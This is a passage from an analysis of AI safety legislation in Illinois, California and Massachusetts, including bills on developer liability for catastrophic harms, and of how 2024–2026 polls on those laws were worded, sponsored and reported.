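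Illinois considered shielding AI developers from liability specifically for catastrophes. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land. Under the bill's main rule, as summarized in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would also have to publish reports on safety and transparency. Critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026).

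SB 1047 would have let the state seek damages from careless developers, meaning those who fail to address a danger that a reasonable developer would have addressed. SB 3444 would excuse careless developers but not reckless ones, who know of a serious danger and go ahead anyway. Read literally, SB 3444 would leave a careless developer open to a lawsuit over one death but not over a hundred, because its protection covers only critical harms.

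OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444 in April. Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, which Fortune (2026) described as requiring public safety plans and reports of catastrophic risks. The bill paired these disclosure rules with liability for developers whose models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the shield after all and had only been "silent on the provision". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprints Transformer's account of this testimony, which adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, a later version of Anthropic's preferred bill that included independent audits. SB 315 became law in July 2026.

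### Opposing an exemption and supporting liability

The highest figure in any poll on catastrophe bills comes from the debate over SB 3444. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, said his organization had asked people in Illinois whether AI companies should be exempt from liability, and that 90% were opposed. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reprints the remark from WIRED. Wisor gave no sample size, dates or exact wording. About 20% were unsure in AIPI's 2024 questions on liability, but at most 10% can have been unsure in the Illinois poll, so the pollster may not have offered "unsure" as an answer.

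Even well-documented 90% opposition to exempting developers from liability would not mean that 90% want a law like SB 1047. "Exempt" suggests special treatment, which people dislike whatever the subject. Voters can also oppose an exemption because they think ordinary negligence law is good enough. If, out of 100 voters, 30 wanted a new law making developers pay for catastrophes, 45 wanted to leave the law as it is, 10 wanted an exemption and 15 were unsure, polls would find 75 opposed to the exemption but only 30 in favor of the new law.

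The Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) offers a documented question, from its September 2025 survey for Demand Progress. Respondents chose between two statements about "liability protections for AI companies". Among 1,700 registered voters, the results were:

- 62% thought people harmed by "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" should be able to hold developers or deployers liable.
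- 20% thought Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon".
- 18% were unsure.

The statement in favor of liability is about bad advice, while the one in favor of protection is about weapons. Respondents who think a developer should pay for helping a terrorist but not for everyday bad advice had no suitable answer. Mentioning weapons only in the statement for protection probably made that answer less attractive. The result shows that few voters want Congress to shield AI companies, which is relevant to bills like SB 3444, but it does not measure support for catastrophe liability separately from support for liability for everyday harms.

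Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) opens with two other findings: 79% of voters wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before release, and 57% wanted more oversight even if it slowed progress.

### Polls in two congressional districts

By May 2026 the main threat to California's law was a proposed federal bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were working on the bill. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, hired Public Policy Polling to survey voters in both members' districts.

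Public Policy Polling's *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026) gives the full questionnaire for Obernolte's district. Respondents were told that Congress was considering legislation by Obernolte that would "weaken or water down existing California laws". The question described those laws as protecting people from "AI’s most dangerous harms, including massive loss to human life", and from biological and chemical weapons. Asked whether Congress should weaken "these laws that aim to protect people" or keep them, 56% of respondents chose keeping them, 16% chose weakening them and 29% were not sure.

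Pollsters next asked respondents how they would react if a candidate for Congress "voted to weaken potentially life-saving AI guardrails". They also asked a parallel pair of questions about laws protecting children from chatbots. The table adds the Massachusetts results from Tech Oversight Project's *Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Congresswoman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), which does not give the question wording.

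| | Obernolte's district | Trahan's district |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in May 2026 | 14–15 | 19–20 |
| Respondents | 866 | 637 |
| Margin of error | ±3.3 points | ±3.9 points |
| Against weakening laws on catastrophic risk | 56% | 63% |
| Against weakening laws on children and chatbots | 58% | 71% |
| Less likely to back a candidate who weakened laws on catastrophic risk | 43% | 58% |
| Less likely to back a candidate who weakened laws on chatbots | 53% | 66% |

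The question on catastrophic risk is slanted, as CalChamber's was in 2024, but in the opposite direction. "Water down" is an accusation, and respondents heard no argument for a single national standard. The omission is serious because the bill would have introduced a federal rule as well as repealing state laws, and respondents in California were not told this. In Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), the group's director complains that the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Respondents also heard a generous account of a state law that mostly requires companies to publish documents.

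Another question opened with the unsourced claim that data centers had raised household utility bills in Southern California by as much as 52%. CalChamber's pollster had similarly given unsourced figures for jobs and investment. The utility bill question came after those on catastrophic risk, so it cannot have affected the answers to them.

The publicity also repeated problems from earlier polls. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte's Constituents Oppose Congressman's Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) describes voters as "overwhelmingly opposed" to Obernolte's agenda, but 56% wanted to keep the laws on catastrophic risk. It calls the respondents likely voters, although the questionnaire describes them as likely primary voters, a smaller and usually more partisan group. However, the Tech Oversight Project published the California questions with the results and offered a "not sure" answer.

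Given such slanted wording, it is surprising that more than a quarter of respondents in Obernolte's district did not say whether to keep laws meant to prevent mass death. Most voters there had backed Donald Trump in 2024, and some respondents may have distrusted the question or known nothing about the laws. The same people also answered questions about chatbot laws, which allows a comparison. In California, respondents were about equally keen to keep both kinds of law, but the share whose support a candidate would lose was 10 points higher for the chatbot laws. The two questions about candidates were worded differently, so the chatbot laws' focus on children may not explain the whole gap.

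### National and Massachusetts polls in June 2026

A national AIPI poll the following month suggests how voters might have answered a fuller question about federal and state law. In that poll, 20% thought states should be allowed to set their own AI rules, 16% thought they should not, and 50% thought they should be allowed to until Congress passes a law. Half of voters seem willing, at least in principle, to let a federal law replace state ones. The result also helps reconcile the conflicting answers Californians gave on this subject in 2024.

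Opinion on acting before harm occurs had barely moved. In the same June poll, 68% preferred a formal safety review before the release of advanced models, and 20% preferred to rely mostly on companies' own tests and step in "mainly after problems occur". When AIPI asked Californians in August 2024 about enforcing safety standards before harm, the split had been 69% to 17%.

The clearest change since 2024 is in who pays for polls. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic sponsored a survey on proposed AI safety legislation in Massachusetts. The survey, reported in *How Massachusetts Sees AI* (Koczela 2026), reached 1,264 registered voters by phone, text message and online, and had a margin of error of 3.7 points after an adjustment for weighting.

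MassINC Polling Group (2026) asked how likely AI was to create serious risks, such as biological weapons or large cyberattacks, "without regulations and legal safeguards". 82% said it was very or somewhat likely. The pollster then asked how much people had heard about state lawmakers' efforts to write safety rules for powerful AI, whereas CalChamber's pollster had asked only about AI in general. 13% had heard a great deal or a fair amount about these efforts, and 81% had heard not very much or nothing.

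Immediately afterward, respondents gave their opinion of a proposal requiring the largest companies to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Attorney General. They had just been thinking about weapons and cyberattacks, so the question order probably raised support for the proposal. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* reports at least 77% support for each of nine provisions, which it summarizes as reporting rules, internal checks, public disclosure and fines. SB 53, which Anthropic had supported in California, has much the same provisions.
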